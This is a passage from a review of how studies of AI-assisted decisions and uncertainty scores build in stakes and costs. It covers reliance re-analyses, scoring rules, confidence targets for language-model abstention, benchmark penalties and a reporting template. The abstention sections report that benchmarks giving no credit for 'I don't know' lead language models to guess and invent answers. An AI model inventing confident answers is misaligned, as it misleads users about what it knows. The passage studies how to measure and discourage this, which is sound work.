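In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Guo and colleagues analysed the five groups that saw the AI's answer, with or without an explanation or a statement of its accuracy. Copying the AI every time would have earned a higher payoff than any of the five groups achieved. The best achievable payoff was only slightly higher than the payoff from copying, because the AI was much better at the task than the people and their judgement could add little. Guo and colleagues conclude that the task was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together than either does alone.

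They also found that participants who learned the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw its reasons highlighted in the text, with a similar reliance loss. A single accuracy figure can't indicate which reviews the AI got wrong, but it can still reduce discrimination loss, which includes misjudging one's own chances of being right. Someone who knows that the AI is usually right can disagree with it only on the few reviews they feel sure about.

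Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used an AI about as accurate as the participants. The re-analysis covers four groups who answered questions from a law-school admission test, three of which were shown different kinds of explanation. People with AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their results. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had caused overreliance. According to the re-analysis, people did follow the AI more often than an ideal user would, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If that is right, warning people to trust the AI less would hardly help, and designers should instead show them which answers are doubtful.

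This conclusion depends on how one estimates the best achievable payoff. Every question is a different text, so we can't tell from the data how often the AI is right on similar questions. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues used a generous estimate, in which the ideal user in effect knows who was right on each question. In the worked case, such a user would earn 95 points instead of 86, and 90 instead of 83 if they had to follow the AI 30 times. The reliance loss would fall from 50% to 33% and the discrimination loss would rise from 33% to 60%, with no change in what participants did. This estimate can therefore make discrimination look like the main problem when it is not. The finding would be weak if it relied on this estimate alone, but Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a cautious one, in which the ideal user can only tell groups of similar cases apart, and discrimination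 was still the main source of loss for the law questions.

In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others answered alone first and could revise after seeing it. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the re-analysis, those who answered first had a smaller reliance loss and a slightly larger discrimination loss. The paper's appendix seems to report the opposite for reliance loss under the cautious estimate, but also states that every conclusion holds, so this result needs checking.

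Participants also gave both a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no answer, and Guo and colleagues report that people did better at the probabilities. Much of this difference may come from the quadratic rule they used to score both kinds of answer. Under that rule, someone who always says "50%" scores 0.75 whatever happens. A yes-or-no answer scores one if right and zero if wrong, so a person has to be right three times out of four to match the person who always says "50%". It is better to compare people's scores with and without AI on the same kind of answer. AI advice improved the probabilities but made little difference to the yes-or-no answers.

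### Unknown priors

People outside the laboratory rarely know how often an AI is right or how common flight delays are. A study that tells participants both rates may be well defined but unlike real use. Letting participants rely on what they already know about flights might seem better.

Hullman and colleagues reply that the researcher is then also testing whether participants' beliefs happen to match the data. They suggest asking participants for their own answer before showing the advice, so that the analysis can treat their knowledge as a second signal. Showing solved examples beforehand can also convey the prior without statistics.

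The reply is convincing about what researchers may call a mistake, but it doesn't show that the results apply to real use. Hullman and colleagues accept this and call any such extrapolation "a leap of faith". Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice may also change how they use it, as the re-arrest study suggests. Guo and colleagues' method needs these initial answers, so the people it measures may rely on AI more sensibly than ordinary users do.

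### Payoffs that the researcher invents

A researcher can choose a payoff that nobody faces outside the study. For example, people vote partly to feel like good citizens, and a bonus can't reproduce that feeling. Critics also warn that imposing one set of values on participants suppresses differences between them that may be worth studying.

Hullman and colleagues answer that a vague payoff makes each participant guess what the researcher wants, and does not bring real-world goals into the laboratory. Differences between participants' guesses then look like differences in skill. Researchers who want to learn what people value can study that first, without judging anyone's decisions, and use the results to set the payoff in a later experiment.

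None of the three re-analyses did this. They gave every right answer the same credit, and the re-arrest study treated jailing a harmless person and releasing someone who reoffends as equally bad. The losses therefore describe how well people scored points, and a judge who weighed those two errors differently could get different results from the same data. Guo and colleagues acknowledge in the published version of their paper that apparent misuse of an AI may only mean that the researcher assumed payoffs different from the participant's.

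### Goals other than payoff

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) criticise the common test of whether people with AI outperform both people alone and AI alone. An inaccurate person with an inaccurate AI can pass it. The test also doesn't measure how large the improvement is, how much time and effort it takes, or whether it comes with more errors for some groups of people.

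Measuring payoffs answers part of this criticism. In the worked case, 81 points and 86 points both pass the common test, but their losses differ. A researcher can also include effort in the payoff. If weighing up each disagreement takes effort worth 0.2 points, doing so 40 times uses eight points' worth of effort to gain at most six points, so copying the AI is the better policy. The researcher can also set a larger penalty for errors that fall mainly on one group, or calculate the losses for each group separately.

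Other goals are harder to convert into points. A hospital may need a doctor who can explain a decision and answer for it, even if the AI would score higher alone. Ferrario and colleagues treat such requirements as conditions that any use of AI must meet before its accuracy counts in its favour. A researcher could likewise rule out ways of deciding that fail these conditions before calculating the best achievable payoff.

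## The costs assumed by uncertainty scores

Guo and colleagues had to choose a payoff before they could judge how well people used AI advice. The standard scores for testing uncertainty estimates without human users also have costs built into them, even though researchers can calculate these scores from a model's probabilities and the true outcomes without explicitly choosing a payoff. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) worked out these costs in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* and proposed scores that make them explicit.

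### The loss from one forecast

Suppose a model gives a patient a probability f of being sick, and a doctor treats the patient if f is above the cost ratio c. Schneider and colleagues divide both costs by their sum, so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. The utility of the forecast is then

- −(1 − c) if the patient is sick and f ≤ c (a miss)
- −c if the patient is healthy and f > c (a false alarm)
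- 0 otherwise.

Suppose model A gives a sick patient a 0.30 probability of disease and model B gives 0.05. At c = 0.5, a doctor using either model leaves the patient untreated and loses 0.5. At c = 0.1, where a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor using model A treats the patient and loses nothing, while a doctor using model B misses the disease and loses 0.9. The models lead to different decisions, and so to different losses, only when c is at least 0.05 and below 0.30.

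### Averaging over many costs

A researcher who doesn't know c can average the loss over many values of it, giving each value a weight w(c):

score = ∫ loss(c) × w(c) dc, from c = 0 to c = 1.

Several familiar scores are averages of this kind. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one. It corresponds to a weight of 2 for every c. The doctor misses a sick patient whenever c is f or higher, so the score is

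∫ 2(1 − c) dc, from f to 1, which equals (1 − f)².

The log-likelihood, written as a loss, is −ln f for a sick patient. Its weight is 1/(c(1 − c)). The factor of 1 − c in the cost of a miss cancels the 1 − c in this weight, leaving 1/c, which integrates from f to 1 to give −ln f. Accuracy puts all its weight on c = 0.5.

| Score (lower is better) | Weight on each cost ratio | Model A (0.30) | Model B (0.05) |
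|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (1 − accuracy) | only c = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score | 2 for every c | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Log loss | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 1.20 | 3.00 |

Researchers who rank models by accuracy therefore treat a missed disease and a needless treatment as equally bad, whether or not they mean to.

Log loss gives the most weight to extreme values of c. The weight is 4 at c = 0.5 and about 101 at c = 0.01, where a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Raising a sick patient's forecast from 0.01% to 1% improves the score slightly more than raising it from 1% to 95%. Schneider and colleagues object that near the extremes one kind of error matters very little, so a doctor could treat everyone or nobody without consulting a model. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) confirms the weights numerically. In simulated bets, adding up the decision losses with these weights reproduced the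 differences in log score to four decimal places.

Schneider and colleagues also reject the Brier score's equal weights as uninformative, since a miss is often much worse than a false alarm. This objection is good in medicine but weaker for a general benchmark. Blocking a job offer does more harm than letting an advertisement through, so a spam filter's c is well above 0.5.

### Why calibration error fits no set of costs

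Expected calibration error, another popular score, does not correspond to any weighting of c. To calculate it, a researcher sorts forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and compares the average forecast in each bin with how often the event happened.

Suppose one of ten patients is sick. A model that gives everyone 10% has a calibration error of zero, although it gives no information about which patient is sick. A second model gives the sick patient 40% and the others 5%. Its forecasts are too low for the sick patient and too high for the rest, so its calibration error is 0.105. Yet the second model leads to better decisions when c is between 0.05 and 0.40 and to the same decisions otherwise, so no choice of costs makes the first model better.

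Schneider and colleagues prove that calibration error does not correspond to a total decision loss under any set of costs. Decision losses add up patient by patient, so whether a change to one patient's forecast raises or lowers the total does not depend on the forecasts for other patients. With calibration error, the same change can help or hurt depending on the other forecasts in the bin. The proof also applies to scores that measure whether a model is more uncertain about its wrong answers than its right ones.

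How well a score matches the costs also depends on the kind of decision. If a clinic has 20 places and wants to fill them with the patients most likely to be sick, only the choice of those 20 matters. None of the seven common scores that Schneider and colleagues examined ranks models correctly for this task, because all of them also count the forecasts for everyone else.

### A score with a stated range of costs

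The proposed alternative is a *prior-weighted utility* score. A researcher chooses a type of decision, weights each possible cost by how plausible it is, and averages the losses using those weights. For decisions such as whether to treat, Schneider and colleagues use a Beta(2, 10) distribution, which gives a weight proportional to c(1 − c)⁹. It peaks at c = 0.1, and 90% of the weight lies between 0.033 and 0.364. Over that range, a miss is between 1.7 and 29 times as bad as a false alarm.

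The choice of weights can change which model scores better. Suppose two patients are sick. Model A gives each a 0.30 probability of being sick, while model B gives one 0.05 and the other 0.95.

| Total for both patients (lower is better) | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors at c = 0.5 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Brier score | 0.98 | 0.91 | B |
| Log loss | 2.41 | 3.05 | A |
| Prior-weighted score, Beta(2, 10) | 0.14 | 0.73 | A |

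A doctor who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm would treat both patients with model A and miss one with model B, so the last two scores give her the right ranking. (With healthy patients in the group, model A's caution could also cause false alarms.)

Under the new score, as under the Brier score and log loss, a model can't improve its expected result by misreporting its probabilities. Buja and colleagues had already proposed Beta weights for scores with this property in 2005, and *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) used weights to represent a mixture of applications. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge this earlier work. Their main additions are the test of whether a score matches a type of decision, and scores for decisions other than a simple yes or no.

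Stated weights still need sound reasoning behind them, because it is easy to get their direction wrong. One dataset in the experiments labels mushrooms as poisonous or edible. If "poisonous" is the event being predicted, Beta(2, 10) sensibly makes missing a poisonous mushroom worse than throwing away an edible one, but if the event is "edible", the same weights make throwing away an edible mushroom the worse mistake.

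*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) may show this problem in practice. It predicts whether an AI agent will succeed at a task, and uses a Beta(2, 4) weight intended to emphasise cases in which an agent is confident and then fails. But with the usual costs of c and 1 − c, the maximum penalty is 1/3 for confidence in a run that fails and 2/3 for doubt about a run that succeeds. Unless the paper defines the costs differently, its weight penalises doubt more heavily than overconfidence.

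### How well the new scores predict losses

Schneider and colleagues trained ten kinds of model on each of five yes-or-no datasets. They ranked the models by each score and by the losses the models would cause in decisions, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. They explain a τ of 0.8 as agreement on 80% of pairs, but without ties it means agreement on 90%.

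The table gives the median τ over 100 repetitions.

| Dataset | Log loss | Brier score | Accuracy | Calibration error | Prior-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Radar signals | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Mushrooms | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
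| Average | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.71 |

The new score did best on every dataset, but its lead over log loss was modest. Its average τ was 0.71, compared with 0.61 for log loss, which means agreement on about 38 of the 45 pairs of models instead of 36. The comparison also favoured the new score, because the researchers drew the cost ratios for the test decisions from the same Beta(2, 10) distribution that defines it. They repeated the test with cost ratios most often near 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9, and report that the new score remained among the best even at 0.9. Accuracy did well when the ratios were most often near 0.5, as expected from the theory.

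The advantage was larger when models predicted a quantity and could decline if their uncertainty was too high. The matching prior-weighted score had an average τ of 0.67 across five datasets, with a range of 0.33 to 0.92. Log loss had an average τ of 0.13, and its τ was −0.48 on wine-quality data, where choosing a model by log loss would have been worse than choosing at random. When the task was to pick the few most promising items from a list, the prior-weighted score did best on only three of the five yes-or-no datasets, and on two datasets no score was closely related to the losses.

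Three case studies used payoffs that did not come from the researchers' own weights. In the first, a Belgian wind farm sells electricity a day ahead and pays for any shortfall or surplus, so not bidding may be better when the forecast is uncertain. The researchers trained models on data from June to November 2024 and calculated what the farm would have earned in December. Both prior-weighted scores had a median τ of 0.16, compared with 0.09 for squared error, −0.16 for log loss and −0.24 for calibration error.

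The intervals for the two new scores both include zero, running from −0.16 to 0.38 and from −0.11 to 0.42, although the paper calls this alignment stable and positive. A τ of 0.16 means agreement on only 58% of pairs. The data also cover only one farm and one month, so this is weak evidence that the new scores would pick the most profitable model.

The second case study used loan applications from two datasets. A default cost the bank 75% of the credit line, and turning away a good customer cost it the profit, so each applicant had a different cost ratio. For example, if a default would cost $7,500 and a refusal $1,500, c is 1,500/9,000, or about 0.17. The prior-weighted score for yes-or-no decisions matched the bank's payoffs best, although many of the cost ratios in one dataset were far from those Schneider and colleagues had assumed. In the third study, a lender with a fixed budget chose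 among risky loans, and the score designed for picking a few items came second. The paper gives both results only as charts.

### Confidence targets for language models

Language models usually don't report a probability with their answers, but they can decline to answer. The test's designer has to decide how many points to deduct for a wrong answer, since a test that deducts none rewards guessing.

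In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four other well-known benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, also give no credit for it. It adds that when developers also use such a benchmark for training, the model learns to guess.

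Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points and declining earns zero. The penalties are

- 0.5/0.5 = 1 point for t = 0.5
- 0.75/0.25 = 3 points for t = 0.75
- 0.9/0.1 = 9 points for t = 0.9.

The 2025 paper misprints the second penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests open models with several wordings of such rules, corrects it to 3.

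The choice of target can change which model looks better. Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Model X answers all of them and gets 70 right. Model Y answers 60, gets 55 right and declines the other 40.

| Target t | Penalty | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 10 |

The ranking changes at a penalty of 0.6 points, or t = 0.375, assuming that both models behave the same way whatever the target. But Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the target so that a model can adapt to it. For example, Model X might be able to identify which of its answers are guesses and decline to give them at t = 0.9. If the instructions don't state the target, a low score may mean only that the model's developers assumed a different one.

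In the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call this an "open rubric" and present it as a test of whether a model declines to answer more often when the stated stakes rise. They also want the rule added to established benchmarks, because separate tests for invented answers rarely affect the rankings that developers care about.

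*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the rule gives a model an incentive to decline but doesn't help it recognize when it is wrong. The paper rescales the points so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Rescaling leaves the best choice at each target unchanged but affects averages across targets. With the original points, one error at each of the three targets above loses 13 points in total, nine of them at t = 0.9. With the rescaled points, the same errors lose 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 points.

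The rescaled points also connect confidence targets to the Brier score. Suppose a model has confidence p in an answer and gives that answer at every target below p. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, a right answer earns half of 1 − (1 − p)², and a wrong one loses half of p². These are half the Brier score's squared errors, with the sign reversed and a fixed reward added for right answers. So a benchmark that tests all targets equally with the rescaled points assumes the same costs as the Brier score.

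### Which tests in 2026 deduct points

Some current tests do penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), one of the tests the company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models, measures factual knowledge and is designed to reward declining to answer over guessing wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, its Net Score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many right answers as wrong ones. Each error therefore cancels one right answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5.

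In version 5.0 of the company's overall index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and how often a model avoids inventing answers counts for 5%, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. Errors still lower a model's place in the index, but readers can't express the penalty as a single confidence target.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that look up answers in a collection of documents. It deducts four points for an error, so answering is worthwhile above 80% confidence. Unlike Kalai and colleagues, the researchers do not tell the products about the penalty, because they want to measure how often the products decline to answer in ordinary use. The test is fair for a customer who needs 80% confidence, but a product built for casual questions may do badly on it even if its confidence estimates are accurate.

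| Test | Right | Wrong | Declined | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, GSM8K and similar | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| AA-Omniscience Net Score | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| *Why RAGs Hallucinate* | 1 | −4 | 0 | 80% |
| *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, three of its rules | 1 | −1, −3 or −4 | 0 | 50%, 75% or 80% |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, at t = 0.85 | 0.15 | −0.85 | 0 | 85% |

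*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) instead uses penalties to test whether a model declines to answer when no option is right. The researchers remove the right option from multiple-choice questions, so every remaining choice loses points and declining is the only safe response. They report separate results for questions that the model had answered correctly every time in the original version. If the model picks an option on one of those, it probably knew the answer but failed to reject the wrong choices.

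### Who should set the costs

Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They allow the targets to be somewhat arbitrary or even random, as long as the instructions include them. A result at t = 0.9 therefore shows how a model responds to a severe penalty, but doesn't show that an error would harm anyone nine times as much as a right answer would help. They also acknowledge that their rule treats all errors as equally serious, so a wrong film title loses as many points as a wrong drug dose.

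Schneider and colleagues want the costs to come from experts and published research on the decision in question. They fixed their own weights before running the experiments, and warn that someone could choose weights so that a favoured model scores best. They suggest moving the peak of the weights by half to check whether the conclusions change.

Medical researchers have an older method that avoids choosing weights. Vickers and Elkin introduced decision-curve analysis in 2006 to compare prediction models over a range of thresholds. For n patients, the net benefit of a model at threshold c is

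(sick patients treated)/n − (healthy patients treated)/n × c/(1 − c).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are sick, and at c = 0.1 a model leads doctors to treat 80 of them and 170 healthy people. Each needless treatment subtracts a ninth of the benefit of a correct one, so the net benefit is 0.080 − 0.170/9, or about 0.061. Treating everyone would give 0.100 − 0.900/9 = 0, the same as treating nobody. At c = 0.02, treating everyone gives about 0.082, so a model is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than that.

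The researcher plots the net benefit of each model against c, along with the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating nobody. Doctors can then find the part of the curve that applies to them by asking how many needless treatments they would accept to catch one case. A doctor who would accept nine has a c of 0.1. If one model is better across the whole plausible range, people can choose it without agreeing on an exact value of c. If the curves cross within that range, the choice depends on whose c is used, so a patient who fears the disease and a hospital short of beds may reasonably choose different models.

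An average such as the prior-weighted score is more convenient for ranking dozens of models, but it hides these crossings. The average also depends on the units used to measure utility. At any single c, net benefit and Schneider and colleagues' utility rank models in the same order. But a decision curve counts each sick patient treated as 1 at every threshold, whereas Schneider and colleagues value avoiding a miss at 1 − c. In the units of a decision curve, the Brier score's weights become 2(1 − c) and those of log loss become 1/c. The Brier score then gives more weight to low values of c, and log loss no longer has unlimited weight near c = 1. Whether a score treats all costs equally therefore depends partly on the units.

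Two other proposals change what the researcher has to specify. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) fixes the cost ratio and averages over how common the disease might be, which suits a hospital that knows its priorities but expects its mix of patients to change. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) starts from the cost of rejecting a model's answer, which Kalai and colleagues' rule sets at zero.

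### The user these scores assume

All these calculations assume that someone acts on the forecast in the best way. Schneider and colleagues define the utility of a forecast as the utility of the best action for a person who believes it. When c is 0.1, this person treats every patient whose forecast is above 10%. A real doctor might read "30%" as "probably healthy" and send the patient home. Model A would then be no more useful than model B. In the film experiments of Marcoccia and colleagues, participants often gave answers even when the stated payments made declining the better choice.

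Schneider and colleagues' calculation also assumes a less capable ideal user than Guo and colleagues do. Guo and colleagues' ideal user knows how an AI's signals relate to the truth and can correct for errors in them. If a model always reported half the true probability, that user would double every figure and decide as well as with accurate probabilities. The user in Schneider and colleagues' calculation would take a true risk of 16% for 8% and miss the disease at c = 0.1. Many users probably fall between the two, since they may learn that a model is too optimistic without knowing by how much.

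Neither decision curves nor prior-weighted scores account for what the doctor already knows. A model could score well by recognising obvious cases that no doctor would miss. A model with a worse score might help more if it flagged the few ill patients whom doctors tend to send home.

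## What to record so that stakes can be compared

Researchers have raised the stakes of a decision by adding a bonus, charging for errors, rewriting a story or changing the weights in a score. These changes are so different that readers can't compare the results to learn what "higher stakes" do until they know what each study changed and what it kept the same.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What varied | What stayed fixed | What is missing |
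|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset audits | The dataset | The four criteria | How much worse one error is than another |
| Intensive-care records | The AI's help and its accuracy | The patients' records | How worried a nurse must be before she acts |
| Invented animal disease | Story, reminders, bonus and the accuracy needed to earn it | The X-rays and the AI | Which of the changes mattered |
| Consultant or program | The company's described losses | The €1 reward and the success rates | How serious students found the losses |
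| Mazes | The bonus and the help with checking | The size of the mazes | The AI's accuracy, which participants had to guess |
| Distorted pictures | What the bonus rewarded | Maximum earnings of £1.80 | Any harm to other people |
| Film questions | Access to AI, gains and losses | The questions | The AI's reliability, and whether losses reduced the base pay |
| Nairobi puzzles | A bonus of $1.30 or $130 | The puzzles | AI advice |
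| Re-analysed reliance studies | Nothing, since the data already existed | Equal credit for every right answer | The costs participants would have assigned to each error |
| Uncertainty scores | The weight on each cost ratio | The models' forecasts | A human user |

None of the experiments varied the harm a mistake would do to a real person, since that would be unethical. But researchers could have filled many of the gaps in the last column by adding a sentence or asking participants one more question.

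### What published studies report

Reviews find similar gaps across the field. Besides risk, Lai and colleagues describe tasks by the expertise they require, how subjective they are and where the reference answers come from. When people supply the answers, as in recognising a horse in a photograph, they rarely need help with the task. People can find tasks very hard when the answers come from events, as in predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. They do little better than chance at spotting deception, for example.

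Risk often goes together with these other characteristics. High-risk tasks usually require expertise and low-risk ones usually do not, so a researcher who compares a cancer scan with a film recommendation changes both the risk and the expertise required. Tasks in the same field can also differ in risk, as diagnosing cancer and annotating clinical notes do in medicine. Lai and colleagues say the stakes of general tasks from AI benchmarks are unclear and depend on the context of use.

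Researchers often choose tasks based on which data are available. Many have studied reoffending because there are popular datasets about defendants, but few have studied hiring, where suitable data are scarce. Lai and colleagues ask researchers to justify their choice of task and to publish the task's characteristics whenever they release a new task or dataset.

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed payment in 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online. The papers date from before December 2023, so practice may have changed.

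| What the paper mentions | Papers (of 97) |
|---|---|
| Base pay and a bonus | 47 |
| Base pay only | 36 |
| A bonus only | 5 |
| Using incentives for a particular purpose | 36 |
| How incentives may have affected the results | 12 |
| How participants learned about the incentives | 5 |
| Nothing about incentives | 8 |

(The review gives 41 for base pay only, but its other counts imply 36. The figure of 41 seems to include the five papers that mention only a bonus.)

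Most of the papers do not explain how the researchers chose the amounts. Even when a paper fully states the bonus, the value of a single decision can be unclear. One study in the review paid $5 to anyone whose accuracy exceeded 65%, so one more right answer was worth $5 to somebody just below that threshold but nothing to somebody far above it. Another study paid 5 cents for a right prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. If participants can't decline to predict, being right instead of wrong is worth 7 cents, the same as with a 7-cent bonus and no penalty, although a loss may feel worse than a missed gain. A third study promised a $2 bonus to at least the top half of participants and then paid everybody. To interpret its results, readers need to know the rule that participants believed applied.

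Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers decide what the incentives are for, set the base pay, design any bonus, ask participants for feedback and consider how the payments may have affected the results. Their reporting template covers the purpose of the incentives, the hourly base pay, the average and median total pay, the largest possible bonus and the rule that links performance to pay.

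They try their advice on two published studies. In one, about planning trips, participants earned £8 an hour plus 20p for each accurate response, and averaged £8.44 an hour in total. The extra 44p would cover only about two accurate responses an hour, unless people took longer than the researchers planned. The median completion time would help show whether they did. Kaur and colleagues also considered a bonus for being right when the AI was wrong, but decided against it because it would have encouraged the behaviour the study was meant to measure.

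The template describes the participant's stakes well, but it has no place for the cost ratio or the AI's error rate. It covers represented stakes only in a suggestion to mention high perceived risk as a reason for penalties.

Studies also measure reliance in different ways. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance. Ten reported how often people switched from a wrong first answer to the AI's right one. Raees and Papangelis warn that the same measure may not suit tasks that differ in difficulty and in the stakes for users. Twenty of the experiments used lay participants, and seven simulated the AI. The review's main categories cover participants, systems and measures, but not pay.

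### A record with eight fields

The record below is an original synthesis that nobody has tested. It should fit on one page when completed, and researchers can enter "unknown" for any item.

| Field | What to write down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and options | What people choose between, and whether they can check the advice or decline | Higher stakes can't make people check more if checking is impossible |
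| Who bears the loss | The participant, somebody else or nobody | Accepting advice unchecked can pay for the person who decides and harm another |
| Payment | Rule, amount per decision, base pay, median time, reminders, and whether losses reduce the base pay | The same maximum can give people very different incentives |
| Worst plausible outcome | What could happen in the real setting, what participants were told, and whether anyone could undo it | A correctable mistake does less harm if somebody notices it in time |
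| Cost ratio | c, or the confidence needed to answer, and where the figure comes from | Rejecting advice that is probably right can be the better choice |
| The AI's errors | How often each kind occurs in the study and in use | The error rate affects what a check is worth |
| Payoff left to gain | Best achievable payoff minus baseline payoff, in money or points | People have little reason to weigh advice if copying it earns almost as much |
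| Perceived stakes | Participants' ratings or answers to control questions, with the scale and the timing | A description may fail to convince anyone |

The same cost ratio can mean different things depending on its source. A c of 0.1 might come from a survey of patients, a doctor's judgement or a payment rule that a researcher chose for convenience. Only the survey shows how patients weigh the two errors.

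The AI's error rate needs two entries because researchers often choose cases that the AI gets wrong. For example, the language model in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) was wrong on four of the eight questions by design.

### The record filled in

The next table completes the record for the maze study with bonuses, the third and fourth film studies with gains and losses, the consultant study, and the factual knowledge benchmark AA-Omniscience.

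| Field | Mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues | Films, Marcoccia and colleagues | Consultant, Filiz and colleagues | AA-Omniscience Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and options | Choose one of four exits; checking is possible | Answer or decline | Follow a consultant or a program; no way to check | Answer or decline |
| Who bears the loss | Participant | Participant | Student; a fictional company in the story | Nobody in the test; the developer may lose a place in the ranking |
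| Payment | $4 for about 20 minutes, plus 1 or 50 cents per correct maze; no reminders described | £0.30, plus or minus 10 cents per answer, zero for declining; reminder at every question; effect of losses on base pay unclear | €1 for success, nothing for failure; a control question checked that students knew this | Plus or minus one point, zero for declining |
| Worst plausible outcome | A missed bonus | A small loss of money, and a false belief that is easy to correct | In the story, a small fall in profit or the end of the company | Not specified |
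| Cost ratio | Not applicable; every wrong exit costs the same | Answer above 50% confidence, from the payment rule | Not applicable; both choices risk the same failure | Answer above 50% confidence, from the scoring rule |
| The AI's errors | Apparently 4 of 16 mazes; no ordinary use | 16 or 17 of 18 stored answers; newer models were often right | 30 in 100, as stated; the program is fictional | The test measures them; rate in use unknown |
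| Payoff left to gain | At most $1 over eight mazes at the higher rate, 2 cents at the lower | About 16 cents over six questions (rough estimate) | Nothing beyond always choosing the program | One point for each wrong answer replaced by "I don't know" |
| Perceived stakes | Not measured | Not measured | Control question about the consequences; no rating | Not applicable; note whether the model knew the rule |

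For the mazes, the payoff left to gain is the difference in pay between copying every AI answer and solving every maze correctly. In each half of the session, the AI was wrong on about two of eight mazes. At 50 cents a maze, a participant who solved all eight would therefore earn about $1 more than one who copied every AI answer.

For the films, copying the AI every time loses money and declining every time earns nothing, so the baseline payoff is zero. People without AI got about 27% of the questions right. Someone with that accuracy who gave only their correct answers and declined the rest would earn about 16 cents (0.27 × 6 × 10). Most people would probably earn less, because few know exactly which of their answers are right.

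In the consultant study, the payoff left to gain is also zero, although choosing the consultant cost students 10 cents on average. So when the best policy is always to follow the same adviser, as it is here, a complete record should also give the cost of the worse choice.

### Payments as working time

Fifty cents may be a large reward in a two-minute study and a trivial one in an hour-long study. One remedy is to divide a payment by the rate of pay:

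working time = payment / pay per minute.

Vasconcelos and colleagues paid $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, so the one-cent bonus equals 3 seconds of pay and the 50-cent bonus 2.5 minutes.

The film studies have no published completion time, but the recruitment platform's minimum was £6 an hour, so £0.30 can pay for at most three minutes. Ten cents is about a quarter of £0.30, or at most about 45 seconds of pay. The difference between a right and a wrong answer was 20 cents, or at most about 90 seconds of pay.

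The students in the consultant study had no hourly rate, so their stakes have to be compared with an outside wage. At Germany's 2024 minimum wage of €12.41 an hour, €1 equals almost five minutes of work, and the 10-cent difference between the two advisers equals 29 seconds. For the Nairobi students, the best comparison is their median income. The standard bonus was about a third of a day's income, and the very high bonus was about 33 days' income.

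| Payment | Equivalent |
|---|---|
| Maze, lower bonus | 3 seconds of study pay |
| Film question, right instead of wrong | at most 90 seconds of study pay |
| Maze, higher bonus | 2.5 minutes of study pay |
| Consultant study, success | almost 5 minutes at the minimum wage |
| Nairobi, standard bonus | about a third of a day's income |
| Nairobi, very high bonus | about 33 days' income |

These figures depend on the rate of pay, so a researcher who pays people badly can make a bonus look generous. If Vasconcelos and colleagues had paid $2 instead of $4, the same 50 cents would equal five minutes of pay. Reporting the local minimum wage as well would guard against this. The 20 minutes is also an estimate from pilot tests. If participants finished in 15 minutes, they earned about 27 cents a minute, and 50 cents was worth a little under two minutes.

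Working time is most useful as a unit for the payoff left to gain. Someone who checked all eight large mazes perfectly would earn extra pay equal to at most five minutes' work at the higher rate and six seconds' work at the lower rate.

### Putting unlike harms on one scale

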